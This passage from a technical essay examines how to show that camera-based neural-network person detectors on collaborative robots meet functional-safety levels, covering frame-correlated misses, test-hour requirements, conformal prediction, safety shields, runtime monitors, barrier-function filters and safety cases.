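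Even if the frames were independent, the comparison would mix up two units. The 0.0000041 is a probability per group of nine frames, whereas PL b limits the number of failures per hour. As an illustration, suppose that the camera records 30 frames a second and that a person is always in view. An hour then contains 108,000 frames, or 12,000 groups of nine, and the expected number of failures is

12,000 × 0.0000041 ≈ 0.05 per hour

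That is one failure every 20 hours, or about 5,000 times the limit for PL b. If a person were in view for only one minute of each hour, the rate would fall to about 0.0008 per hour, still 80 times the limit.

If frames were independent, this would be easy to fix by using more of them. Each extra frame would make a failure about four times less likely, so groups of 15 frames would meet PL b even with a person always in view. But longer groups give a person time to walk further, from 0.48 m in the 0.3 seconds that nine frames take to 0.80 m in the half second that 15 take. The system will usually detect the person sooner, but the separation distance has to allow for the slowest case.

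Combining frames in this way also increases false alarms, because a detection in any of the nine frames stops the arm. If 1 percent of frames contained a false alarm, independently of each other, about 8.6 percent of the nine-frame groups would contain at least one. The arm would get about 1,000 needless stop commands an hour, too many for a factory to keep using the system. Kurzidem and colleagues leave false alarms out of their calculation because only misses can violate the safety requirement.

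Pai avoids the confusion of units by starting from the event that matters. His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. To meet the safety target, the system may miss the sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. It examines 12 frames and needs at least six detections to confirm a sign, which protects against isolated false alarms. Pai uses the binomial formula to calculate that the network may miss the sign in at most 12.4 percent of frames. The system would miss about 1.5 percent of signs if its network had the Fraunhofer detector's miss rate.

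The natural event to count for a cobot is a person's approach to the arm. If workers approach 20 times an hour, PL b allows the system to miss one approach in two million. To compare the network with this limit, an engineer needs the probability that it misses a person over a whole approach, which the miss rate for single frames doesn't show.

### Misses that last

Independence is a much bigger problem than the units. Consecutive frames are a thirtieth of a second apart, so a person tying a shoe looks nearly the same in all nine frames, and the network will tend to give nearly the same answer. Kurzidem and colleagues know this, and next to the calculation they show two systematic failures of their own detector, one with a person bending down to tie a shoe and one with a person mostly hidden behind a box. By their own condition, the nine-frame result doesn't yet apply to this detector.

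Even a small share of lasting misses undermines the calculation. Suppose that 1 percent of misses persist because the worker stays crouched, while all the others are independent. The probability of nine misses in a row is then about 0.01 × 0.2518, or 0.0025, about 600 times the team's figure. Adding frames no longer helps, because the probability stays near 0.0025 with 15 or even 90 frames while the worker remains crouched.

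Differences between people have a similar effect, even if each person's frames are independent. Suppose 80 percent of people are easy to detect and the network misses them in 10 percent of frames, while it misses the other 20 percent in 86 percent of frames. The average miss rate is again about 0.25. But a person in the difficult group has a 0.86⁹, or 26 percent, chance of going undetected for nine frames, so the overall probability is about 5 percent. These proportions are also illustrative, but the test set's overall miss rate is as consistent with them as with everyone being equally easy to detect.

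Real detectors perform very differently in different conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), another study involving Fraunhofer IKS, tested YOLOv12, a recent detector, on driving images. The detector found 65 percent of people both overall and in clear daylight, 58 percent on rainy nights, and only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. The true rate in fog is uncertain because there were so few cases. The overall figure looks very precise because it is based on 24,650 people, but it doesn't show the weakness in fog or how little data there is on it.

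Programs that track objects from frame to frame face the same problem, because most assume that misses are independent from one frame to the next. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a laser-based detector that lost a car for three frames and then found it again. With a miss rate of 5 percent and independent misses, the tracker would have calculated only an 11 percent chance that the car was still there. Allowing for persistent misses raised the figure to 87.5 percent. In a cobot cell, a tracker that assumed independent misses would likewise stop tracking a crouching worker too soon.

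It can be dangerous for a tracker to drop an object that is still there. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car's tracker drops a stopped vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. This crash requires consecutive misses, so a detector that missed every third frame would never cause it, but one that missed far fewer frames could.

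*TRIM* (2026) gives indirect evidence that neighbouring frames can add little information. It describes a monitor designed to detect a 3D object detector's errors from the detector's activations. When the researchers set the monitor to catch 95 percent of errors, its false-alarm rate was 82.6 percent with one frame and 77.4 percent with eight, a much smaller improvement than eight independent frames should have given.

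Pai also uses a formula that assumes frames are independent, though he accepts that consecutive frames are not. He argues that engineers may use it to set a requirement for the network, but must verify the finished system with realistic, correlated image sequences. This distinction seems right. The Fraunhofer calculation uses the formula for verification, because it starts from a measured miss rate and ends with the conclusion that the system meets its target.

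A team could instead record continuous video and count how often the network misses somebody nine times in a row. To show with 95 percent confidence that the probability of such a run is below 0.00001 per sequence, the team would need 300,000 independent sequences without one. Those sequences would total only 25 hours of video, but sequences recorded back to back would hardly be independent. Showing a rate below 0.00001 per hour would take 300,000 hours without such a run.

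### Three million hours of testing

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. After T hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/T. This gives the three million hours for PL d, and 300,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous running, for PL b. If one failure occurs during the test, the 3 becomes 4.7, and the PL d test grows to 4.7 million hours.

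A hundred cells running in parallel could complete the PL d test in about three and a half years. But someone would also have to find the misses in three million hours of video, which at 30 frames a second is more than 300 billion frames.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes the classic argument against relying on such tests. Butler and Finelli worked at NASA, where the target for critical software could be a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A single copy of a system that just met this target would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Their conclusion applies to failure rates below 0.0000001 per hour, which they call ultrareliability. PL b and PL d both lie in the range they call moderate, so their argument doesn't rule out a test for a cobot,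 although three million hours is a lot for one product.

When a system fails during a test, engineers repair it, and its reliability improves. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used test data from a command and control system to examine how far this can go. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times the updated estimate. Testing first reveals the faults that cause frequent failures, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

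A person detector will probably improve in a similar way. The Fraunhofer team soon found that people tying their shoes were a problem, but a rare combination of clothing, pose and light may not occur in years of recording. Repairing a network is also riskier than repairing other software. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make any program much less reliable, and retraining can change millions of weights at once. Hours recorded with the old version are then weak evidence about the new one, unless the engineers can show that the new version is at least as good in every situation that matters.

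According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general functional safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### Ways to shorten the test

Simulation is the most obvious way to save time. A thousand simulators, each running ten times faster than real time, would get through three million hours in less than two weeks. Simulated images also come with the worker's position, so nobody has to label them. Butler and Finelli doubted that accelerated tests could help with real-time systems, because computing and checking each answer usually takes at least as long as it does in operation. Cheap parallel computing has weakened that objection.

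Littlewood and Strigini's objection, that the test cases must be statistically representative of real use, is harder to answer. If workers in the simulator rarely crouch, the measured miss rate will be low even if the network handles crouching badly. Simulation is therefore better for finding faults than for establishing a miss rate per hour.

Engineers can also use Bayesian methods to include what they knew before the test. These methods start with a belief about the failure probability and update it as results arrive. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n trials with f failures, the estimate is (f + 1)/(n + 2), so 998 trials without a failure give an estimate of 0.001. A more favourable starting belief would reduce the number of trials needed, but somebody has to justify that belief.

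*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines how far an expert's judgement can support such a claim. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a detector misses fewer than one approach in a million. In the worst case, the detector always fails if the expert is wrong, so the overall probability of a miss is about 0.01. To support a claim of one in a million, the expert would have to be nearly certain, and experience with earlier networks can hardly justify that certainty.

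Researchers are trying to limit the influence of optimistic assumptions in statistical assessments. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider a collection of starting beliefs and calculate the lowest probability of failure-free operation that any of them gives, so the result depends less on one expert's confidence. But the method treats failures as the outcomes of repeated independent trials, an assumption that separate approaches by different workers would fit much better than consecutive frames. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) proposes a way to estimate PFHD from limited recordings of human motion.

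Herd and colleagues propose collecting field evidence by running the network in shadow mode, in which it processes real images but does not influence the machine. They keep a separate count for each situation and weight the counts by how often each situation occurs. In a cobot cell, a laser scanner could protect people during this period and help label the images. Whenever the scanner detected something and the network detected nobody, a person could check whether it was a trolley or a missed worker. This would find only misses within the scanner's plane, but it would greatly reduce the video to review.

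Using two independent channels could reduce the amount of testing the most. Suppose a camera system misses one approach in 1,000, a second sensor also misses one in 1,000, and the two fail independently. Together they would miss one in a million, yet engineers could test each with a few thousand approaches. But independence is again hard to show, and Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish it for separately written programs at the levels they consider. Networks trained on the same public photographs seem even more likely to fail together, since both learn from the same few examples of crouching people.

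Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif built a system that uses redundant AI methods to detect people and their joints. In a real-world test, it stopped the robot before a collision. They conclude that using AI to detect people in safety-related settings is "not impossible", and a demonstration can't support much more than that.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a way to combine two channels that doesn't require showing that they fail on different inputs. It pairs a complex channel with one so simple that it may contain no faults. The probability that the system fails is at most the probability that the complex channel fails multiplied by the probability that the simple one contains any fault. If these are 0.001 and 0.01, the limit is 0.00001. A light curtain or a scanner could perhaps serve as the simple channel within the area it covers.

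### Occlusion, poses and clothing

PROTECT also relies on information from outside the network. Kurzidem and colleagues sorted the dangerous misses into occlusion, unusual poses and unexpected appearance, and chose remedies that add this information.

Occlusion occurs when something, such as a box a person is carrying, hides part or all of that person from a camera. The team uses three cameras to address this. This should work well for the box, which rarely hides someone from all sides, but less well for a worker leaning under a machine, because all three cameras are on the ceiling. Other options include networks that estimate the positions of joints and networks that look for separate body parts. The first option may be unreliable, since Bricher and Müller found that their joint network often failed to locate limbs even in ordinary poses.

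Most training photographs show people standing or walking, so a network may miss someone in an unusual pose, such as crouching, lying on the floor or tying a shoe. The team could have added images of these poses to the training data, but it chose the motion detector, which doesn't depend on what a person looks like. However, people in unusual poses often keep still, and a worker who has collapsed beside the arm may not move at all. The motion detector therefore can't be the fault-free simple channel, because it is known to miss people in one of the situations it is meant to cover.

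Unexpected appearance covers fire-protection suits, uniforms and anything else that greatly changes how a person looks. Extra cameras help little, because a fire suit looks unfamiliar from every angle and the images all go to the same kind of network. Kurzidem and colleagues suggest more varied training images and methods for adapting a network to new surroundings. Fraunhofer IKS also relies on the motion detector to find people in protective gear. But the system has to ignore some movement so that the arm can keep working when AGVs pass, and it might then also ignore a worker in a fire suit walking beside an AGV.

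The white paper leaves evaluating these remedies to another round of the cycle, so it is unclear how many of the 1,897 misses they would have prevented. The project doesn't seem to have published a second miss rate. In November 2026, the institute's news page, *News from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS*, still featured the white paper and listed no newer results for the detector.

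The project's other public reports describe aims and demonstrations. Fraunhofer IKS's *Simplicity meets efficiency* (2025) announced that the detector would be shown at a trade fair that June as part of work to replace conventional safety concepts. At the end of 2025, the two institutes presented it at a workshop in Augsburg to machine builders, robotics and sensor companies, and TÜV, a group of German testing and certification bodies.

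Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net* makes a more modest claim, describing the joint demonstrator as an assistance system "in addition to conventional safety measures like light barriers". The barriers would also stop the arm whenever an AGV crossed them, the interruption the project was meant to avoid.

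## Bounding prediction error and stopping the robot in time

A worker the cameras have detected keeps moving while the arm brakes, so the system also has to allow for that movement. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, by Jakob Thumm of Stanford University and four co-authors, describes a system that predicts where a person's joints could be over the next 0.4 seconds and stops the arm before it can reach them. The researchers also calculate an upper bound of 0.00000095 on the system's probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFHD), just below the PL d limit of 0.000001. The bound is an hourly rate and doesn't require consecutive frames to be independent, so it avoids the two main problems with the Fraunhofer calculation. However, the bound comes from a simulation, and small changes to the simulated conditions would push it over the limit.

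### From two images to a predicted movement

Two cameras film the person from different angles, 25 times a second. In each image, the network YOLO26 locates 13 joints, such as the wrists and knees. For each joint it also outputs a covariance matrix, which describes how far the true position may lie from the estimate in each direction. A program then triangulates each joint's position in space. Each image places the joint somewhere along a line from the camera, and the joint is where the two lines meet. The program carries the uncertainty through this calculation, so a wrist that is hard to locate in one image also gets an uncertain position in space.

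A second network takes the last 50 poses, which cover two seconds, and predicts the next ten, again with an uncertainty for each joint. Its predictions aren't especially accurate. Given exact past positions, its average error was 2.2 cm at 80 milliseconds ahead and 6.9 cm at 400 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 and 8.8 cm from assuming that the person stays still. This inaccuracy matters less because the next step measures the size of the errors and sets the safety margin accordingly.

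### Conformal prediction

The network's uncertainty estimates, like an object detector's scores, can be overconfident. Conformal prediction corrects them using calibration data, which are recordings held out from training.

Suppose an engineer measures nine errors in the predicted position of a wrist and sorts them: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 11 and 19 cm. The engineer wants a sphere around the next predicted position that has at least an 80 percent chance of containing the wrist. For n errors and a target probability of 1 − ε, the radius is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the radius is the eighth smallest error, 11 cm. This works because the new error, if it comes from the same source as the old ones, is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined list. It therefore has an 80 percent chance of being among the first eight, where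 it is no larger than 11 cm.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee holds for any model, but a bad one may produce regions too large to be useful. High targets also need a lot of data. At the Stanford-led team's target of 99.99 percent, the required rank is higher than the number of errors unless there are at least 9,999 errors.

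A resting hand is easier to predict than a reaching one, so a single radius for every situation would be larger than the resting hand needs. The researchers divide each error by the network's own uncertainty for that joint and rank the ratios. If the ratio at the required rank is 4, a resting hand with an uncertainty of 2 cm gets a sphere with a radius of 8 cm, and a reaching hand with an uncertainty of 6 cm gets one of 24 cm. Each joint has its own ratio for each of the ten predicted moments.

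The guarantee depends on the new data being exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that every order of the combined data is equally likely. This condition can fail when a factory hires someone who moves faster than the people in the calibration recordings, or when people change their movements in response to the robot arm. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, point out that data from a controlled system are not exchangeable, since each state depends on earlier states and commands. They account for this with a variant of the method that gives the calibration data different weights. *CUPS* (2025), a method for estimating human poses and body shapes, addresses the same problem by calculating how far the true coverage could fall short of the target.

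Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups making up 90 and 10 percent of a population. If the predicted regions are always right for the larger group and always wrong for the smaller one, they still achieve 90 percent coverage. In a robot cell, the smaller group might be workers who are crouching. An engineer who knows beforehand that crouching makes a difference can make the guarantee hold for each group by calibrating them separately, but a 99.99 percent target would then require at least 9,999 measured errors from crouching workers alone.

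### A stop that is always available

The predicted spheres go to SARA shield, a program that determines whether the robot may make its next movement. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. It uses reachability analysis to calculate everywhere a moving object could be during a given period.

Every 4 milliseconds, the shield plans one short step of the intended movement, followed by a complete braking manoeuvre. It calculates which parts of the workspace the robot and the person could each occupy during this plan. If the two regions don't overlap, the robot carries out the intended step. Otherwise it brakes, using the manoeuvre from the last plan that passed the check. A robot that starts from rest therefore always has a verified stop available, whatever movements its control program selects.

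The shield joins the spheres of neighbouring joints into capsules that cover the whole body, such as one around the elbow, forearm and wrist. The predicted poses are 40 milliseconds apart, so the shield also enlarges the spheres to allow for movement between poses. At an assumed top speed of 2.0 m/s, this adds at most 8 cm.

The shield can also use power and force limiting, with a lower energy limit wherever the arm could clamp a body part. In experiments that Thumm and colleagues cite, critical skin injuries occurred at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part was free to move away. A robot that can rule out clamping may therefore move much faster, but it needs the positions of the person's limbs to do so.

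### From prediction errors to failures per hour

A wrong prediction doesn't necessarily lead to an accident. If a hand leaves its predicted sphere while the arm is on the other side of the cell, nothing happens. The Stanford-led team therefore separates two events. F is a prediction failure, in which at least one joint lies outside its sphere. D is a dangerous failure, in which the robot touches the person after the shield has approved the movement. Without a prediction failure the shield's check would have ruled out the contact, so D can occur only together with F. This gives

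PFHD = N × P(F) × P(D | F)

where N is the number of checks per hour and P(D | F) is the probability of contact once a prediction has failed. With one check every 4 milliseconds, N is 3,600 ÷ 0.004 = 900,000.

To estimate P(F), the researchers ran the system on recordings from Human3.6M, a public dataset of videos of people with motion-capture measurements of their joints, and counted 436 prediction failures. Consecutive predictions share 49 of their 50 input poses, so one failure tends to be followed by another. The researchers measured how long this dependence lasts and reduced their effective sample size accordingly, which gave an upper bound of 0.013 on P(F). This bound is about 80 times the miss rate for a single joint because each prediction covers 13 joints at ten moments, and missing any of these 130 positions counts as a failure.

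For P(D | F), the researchers simulated a robot on a pick-and-place task and replayed the failed predictions at random positions and orientations around it. In 265 billion placements, the robot touched the person four times. With so few contacts, the true rate could be much higher than the observed one. At the required level of confidence, the standard formula allows for an expected number of about 21.5 contacts instead of 4, so the upper bound on P(D | F) is 21.5 divided by 265 billion, or 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹. The result is

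900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

with a confidence of 99.999 percent. Multiplying by 900,000 is valid even though consecutive checks are closely related, because an expected number of failures is a sum of probabilities whether or not the failures occur together. If a failure lasts for 50 checks, the Stanford-led team's formula counts it 50 times, so persistent failures make the estimate too high rather than too low.

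The margin below the PL d limit is very thin. A fifth contact among the 265 billion placements would have raised the bound to about 1.03 × 10⁻⁶, missing the target. However, much of the bound is an allowance for the small number of contacts, and a longer simulation would reduce that allowance. If contacts continued at the same rate, the bound would approach 1.8 × 10⁻⁷.

### Smaller regions at a higher risk

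The usual alternative to predicting a movement is to assume the worst. ISO 13855, the standard on how far safeguards must be from a hazard, supplies the assumed speeds. In the researchers' version of this model, each joint starts from its last estimated position and may move at up to 2.0 m/s in any direction. They compared the model with their own system and two variants of it:

| Method | Median volume of region | Joint positions outside region | Simulated contacts | Bound on PFHD |
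|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13855 motion model | 0.686 m³ | 5 in a million | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one strict ratio for all joints | 0.413 m³ | 1 in a million | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Conformal, separate ratios | 0.090 m³ | 160 in a million | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Network's own uncertainty, uncorrected | 0.011 m³ | 6,800 in a million | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The median region with separate ratios is 7.6 times smaller by volume than in the ISO model. Because volume grows with the cube of the radius, the median radius only about halves, from about 55 cm to 28 cm, so the robot can typically work about 27 cm closer to the person. That could be an advantage at a shared bench, but the bound on dangerous failures is about six times higher than with the ISO model.

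The bottom row is the strongest evidence for conformal prediction. Using the network's uncertainties without correcting them raised the bound to one dangerous failure every 62 hours. The strict variant has the lowest bound, and its median region is still smaller than the ISO model's, so it seems to suit a cautious factory. However, its largest regions are about twice as large as the ISO model's, so the robot would sometimes stop for a person who was far away.

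### What the bound rests on

The 99.999 percent confidence accounts only for chance variation in sampling from the researchers' data, which come from just seven people. The researchers trained the system on recordings of five people from Human3.6M, calibrated it on half of a sixth person's recordings, and tested it on a seventh person. The simulation replayed that person's 436 failures an average of 600 million times each. These replays thoroughly sampled where the arm might be when a prediction fails, but they didn't measure how badly predictions might fail for other people.

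One person's data may not transfer perfectly to another. The calibration target was a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 joint positions, but the rate on the test person was 1.6 in 10,000. The difference could be chance, especially if the calibration set contained few independent movements. It could also arise because the two people moved differently, so that their data were not exchangeable.

The researchers also removed every movement in which a body part exceeded 2.0 m/s, because the ISO model assumes that such movements don't happen. This makes the comparison with the ISO model fair, but the PFHD bound doesn't cover these faster movements, which a worker may well make when grabbing at a falling part. An earlier version of the paper, which used a limit of 1.6 m/s, gives an idea of their effect. The researchers reported that people in the recordings exceeded that limit. The ISO model's regions contained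 only 97.93 percent of joint positions, and the conformal regions contained 98.25 percent against a target of 99 percent.

The system assumes that exactly one person is in view. If it finds nobody, it treats the image as an unfamiliar input, not as a clear workspace. This is much safer than S2DeMa's rule of deleting uncertain detections, but it means the system has no valid prediction for an empty cell, which is when a robot could run fastest. A second worker is a more serious problem, because the shield would have no region for that person.

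The simulated person is always within 10 metres of the robot but is in its path for only 2.3 minutes per operating hour. If the probability of contact grows in proportion to this time, the bound grows as follows:

| Time in the robot's path per hour | Bound on PFHD | Range in which it falls |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 minutes (simulated) | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d |
| 5 minutes | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c |
| 10 minutes | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | PL b |
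| 30 minutes | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | PL a |
| 60 minutes | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | PL a |

The bound crosses the PL d limit if the worker spends about seven more seconds per hour in the robot's path. A new simulation of a busier cell would produce more contacts and therefore a tighter bound than simple scaling does. But even the observed rate, based on four contacts with no allowance for chance, would reach the limit at about 13 minutes per hour. A worker who shares an engine block with the robot, as in Bricher and Müller's cell, could easily spend longer than that in its path.

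Simulation is still a sensible way to avoid three million hours of failure-free testing, and the researchers say the simulated positions should match those in the real workplace. An engineer could record where people stand in a particular cell, as Bajrami and colleagues did, and rerun the simulation with those positions. The prediction failures would also have to come from people doing that job in that cell.

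The physical test was more limited. The researchers connected the system to a Franka robot arm, and in every trial the arm stopped before the person could reach it. However, they used one depth camera instead of the two ordinary cameras in the Human3.6M recordings, so the position errors may have differed from those on which the PFHD bound is based. The median prediction also took 66 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, while a new image arrived every 40 milliseconds. The researchers leave real-time guarantees to future work.

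They also state that a bound on PFHD is not enough to achieve a performance level. Their system has a single channel with no redundant hardware, so it can't meet Category 3 on its own, whatever its PFHD. A failed graphics card could disable the whole prediction system.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A conformal guarantee no longer applies once the data change, so the Stanford-led team added a monitor for out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the training and calibration data. The monitor estimates how strongly the network's output depends on combinations of weights that the training data left poorly determined. A high estimate suggests that the network is extrapolating. One copy checks the camera image and another checks the sequence of poses.

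Stopping at every alarm would make the robot useless. If each prediction required the last 50 images to be accepted, and the monitor wrongly rejected 5 percent of images independently of each other, the system would have no valid prediction 92.3 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The researchers therefore replace a rejected pose with the one the system had predicted for that moment, and accept a new prediction as long as the last three poses came from accepted images. In their test, this raised the share of valid motion predictions from 68.7 to 74.7 percent. They acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee, because the calibration did not include reused predictions.

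The monitor prevented almost no dangerous errors in the main test, removing only 2 of the 436 prediction failures. The PFHD bound rose slightly, from 9.48 to 9.50 × 10⁻⁷, presumably because the monitor also removed correct predictions. It was excellent, however, at distinguishing the usual images of people from pictures of tigers, scoring 0.9976 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These results are consistent because the 436 failures came from ordinary laboratory recordings of a person, which looked much like the training data.

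*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), explains that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. It recommends judging a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches rather than by how well it recognises unfamiliar data. By that standard, a monitor's score for spotting unfamiliar images, such as tigers, is weak evidence that it will protect a worker.

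Combining several kinds of monitor reduces the number of errors that get through, but the monitors also reject correct results. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. One checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operational design domain. Another compared properties such as brightness and the number of edges with those of the training images. The third compared the network's internal values with those it produces for correct detections. Without monitors, the network made an error in 20.2 percent of images. With all three, errors got through in 10.5 percent, but the monitors also rejected correct results in 31.1 percent of all images.

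Dario and colleagues conclude that such losses are still too high for safety-critical use. A cobot that stopped for nearly a third of its images because of false alarms would be slower than one with a laser scanner, and half of the errors would remain. When the researchers damaged the images, the check on image properties usually did much better. With the strongest noise, it caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. The check on internal values caught far fewer of these errors, and the check on position and angle couldn't detect the damage at all. In a factory, a check on image properties could help detect a dirty lens or a failed lamp. But a worker crouching in grey overalls under normal lighting changes the overall brightness and contrast very little, so the check would be unlikely to reject the image.

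### Filters that correct the robot's commands

SARA shield belongs to an older tradition of safety monitors that check a system's actions but not its perception. Ferreira and colleagues describe an example in which a mobile robot compares its braking distance with the distance a laser measures to the nearest obstacle. Such monitors are simple enough to be very reliable, but they often assume the measured position is correct, which is reasonable when it comes from a laser but much less so when it comes from a neural network.

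Control barrier functions are a common alternative to a shield that switches between moving and braking. An engineer defines a function h that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the boundary. The controller then has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

which means that the remaining margin may shrink only at a rate proportional to its size. With γ = 9.65 per second, a margin of 10 cm may shrink at up to 0.97 m/s, and a margin of 1 cm at up to 0.10 m/s. The robot therefore slows down smoothly as it approaches the boundary. At each step, an optimisation program chooses the command closest to the intended movement that still satisfies the condition.

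Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, used this value of γ in a filter for speed and separation monitoring. Their h is the smallest predicted distance between person and robot during an emergency stop, minus a fixed 25 cm margin. The prediction accounts for whether the person is speeding up or slowing down, whereas the standard method assumes the person approaches at a constant speed. In a simulation lasting just over four hours and using recorded human movements, a UR10e arm completed 789 laps of its task with the new filter and 41 with the standard method. A simpler barrier-function controller completed 994 laps, but it swerved so far from its path that it reached only 63 percent of its target points.

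In the researchers' test on a real robot, the predicted distance sometimes fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the arm couldn't reverse quickly enough when the person moved suddenly. They still conclude that their approach "mathematically guarantees safety", but the theorem behind the filter applies only if the positions are right and the arm can accelerate as required. They suggest enlarging the 25 cm margin to cover errors in the estimates of human movement, which would reduce the gain in speed. Those estimates come from a camera that tracks 18 points on the body, with a radar as a second check on the person's position.

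Another approach adjusts the margin to the situation. Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, trained a network to forecast a worker's hand position and widened the margin whenever the forecast was uncertain. They tested the method on a six-joint arm, partly with a dummy hand moved by another robot so that each test could be repeated exactly. The arm violated its safety distance far less often than with earlier barrier functions. But the network estimates its own uncertainty, without conformal calibration, and the bottom row of the Stanford-led team's comparison shows the risk of relying on such values.

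Safety depends on the person's true position, but the filter has only an estimate. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes that when robots follow one another by camera, treating the estimate as the truth can violate the constraints the filter is meant to enforce. One remedy is to check the estimated position and add a safety margin. Another is to find a command that is safe for every position the person might be in. According to *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026), methods that check a single position tend to permit collisions as the error grows, while those that consider every possible position become too cautious when it is unclear which way to steer.

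Both remedies require a limit on the error, and the proof for SARA shield likewise assumes that the system can measure the person's position with bounded error and delay. In the shield's original experiments, Thumm and colleagues met this assumption with a motion-tracking system, which few factories could ask their workers to tolerate. The later vision system uses conformal spheres instead. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) similarly builds a conformal bound on the estimation error into a barrier-function filter and derives a probability that the true state stays safe for a limited time. In both cases, the guarantee for the robot's movement depends on the quality of the calibration data.

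Suppose a worker is kneeling behind a crate, and YOLO26 places its 13 joints on a coat hanging from a trolley instead of on the worker. Unless the monitor rejects the image, the system draws its spheres around the coat. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield then correctly verifies that the arm can stop before it reaches the coat, while the arm continues towards the worker.

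## A full safety argument for a person detector

A detector's miss rate, a proof about its controller and a bound on its prediction errors each support only part of the claim that a robot is safe. A safety case joins such evidence into one argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as evidence with a clear and defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular setting. Rules for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases.

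*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, a system that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and a car differs from a cobot in important ways. But the whole argument is public, including the test reports, so outsiders can check it.

The nearest published work on robots mostly concerns functions other than person detection. Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, review their experience of building a safety case for a robotic glovebox that handles nuclear material. The University of York describes a project to assure a learned controller for a robot arm in such a glovebox. Dennis (2023) presents a safety case for a hypothetical AI robot on a British nuclear site. For cobots, *Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Needs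 Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (2021) proposes writing an assurance case for each risk identified in the ordinary machinery risk assessment.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each can be supported directly by evidence, such as a test report. Engineers usually draw this as a tree, with notes that state the assumptions and the conditions under which each claim holds. The top claim in SMIRK's safety case is that the pedestrian detector meets its assigned safety requirements within its operational design domain. One note states the assumption that those requirements are the right ones.

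Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues developed at the University of York and published in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Its six stages are scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. As in the ISO/PAS 8800 cycle that the Fraunhofer team used, engineers should return to earlier stages whenever a later one reveals a problem. Each stage has a template argument that engineers complete with their own documents, data and results. SMIRK's safety case has 34 such items.

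### Scope and requirements

The scoping stage defines what the learned component does and where it operates. SMIRK's radar first detects an object in front of the car. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The operational design domain is a straight country road on a clear day, with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

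Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something harmless, which they call ghost braking. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do nothing about ghost braking. SMIRK must therefore brake "if and only if" it is about to hit a pedestrian.

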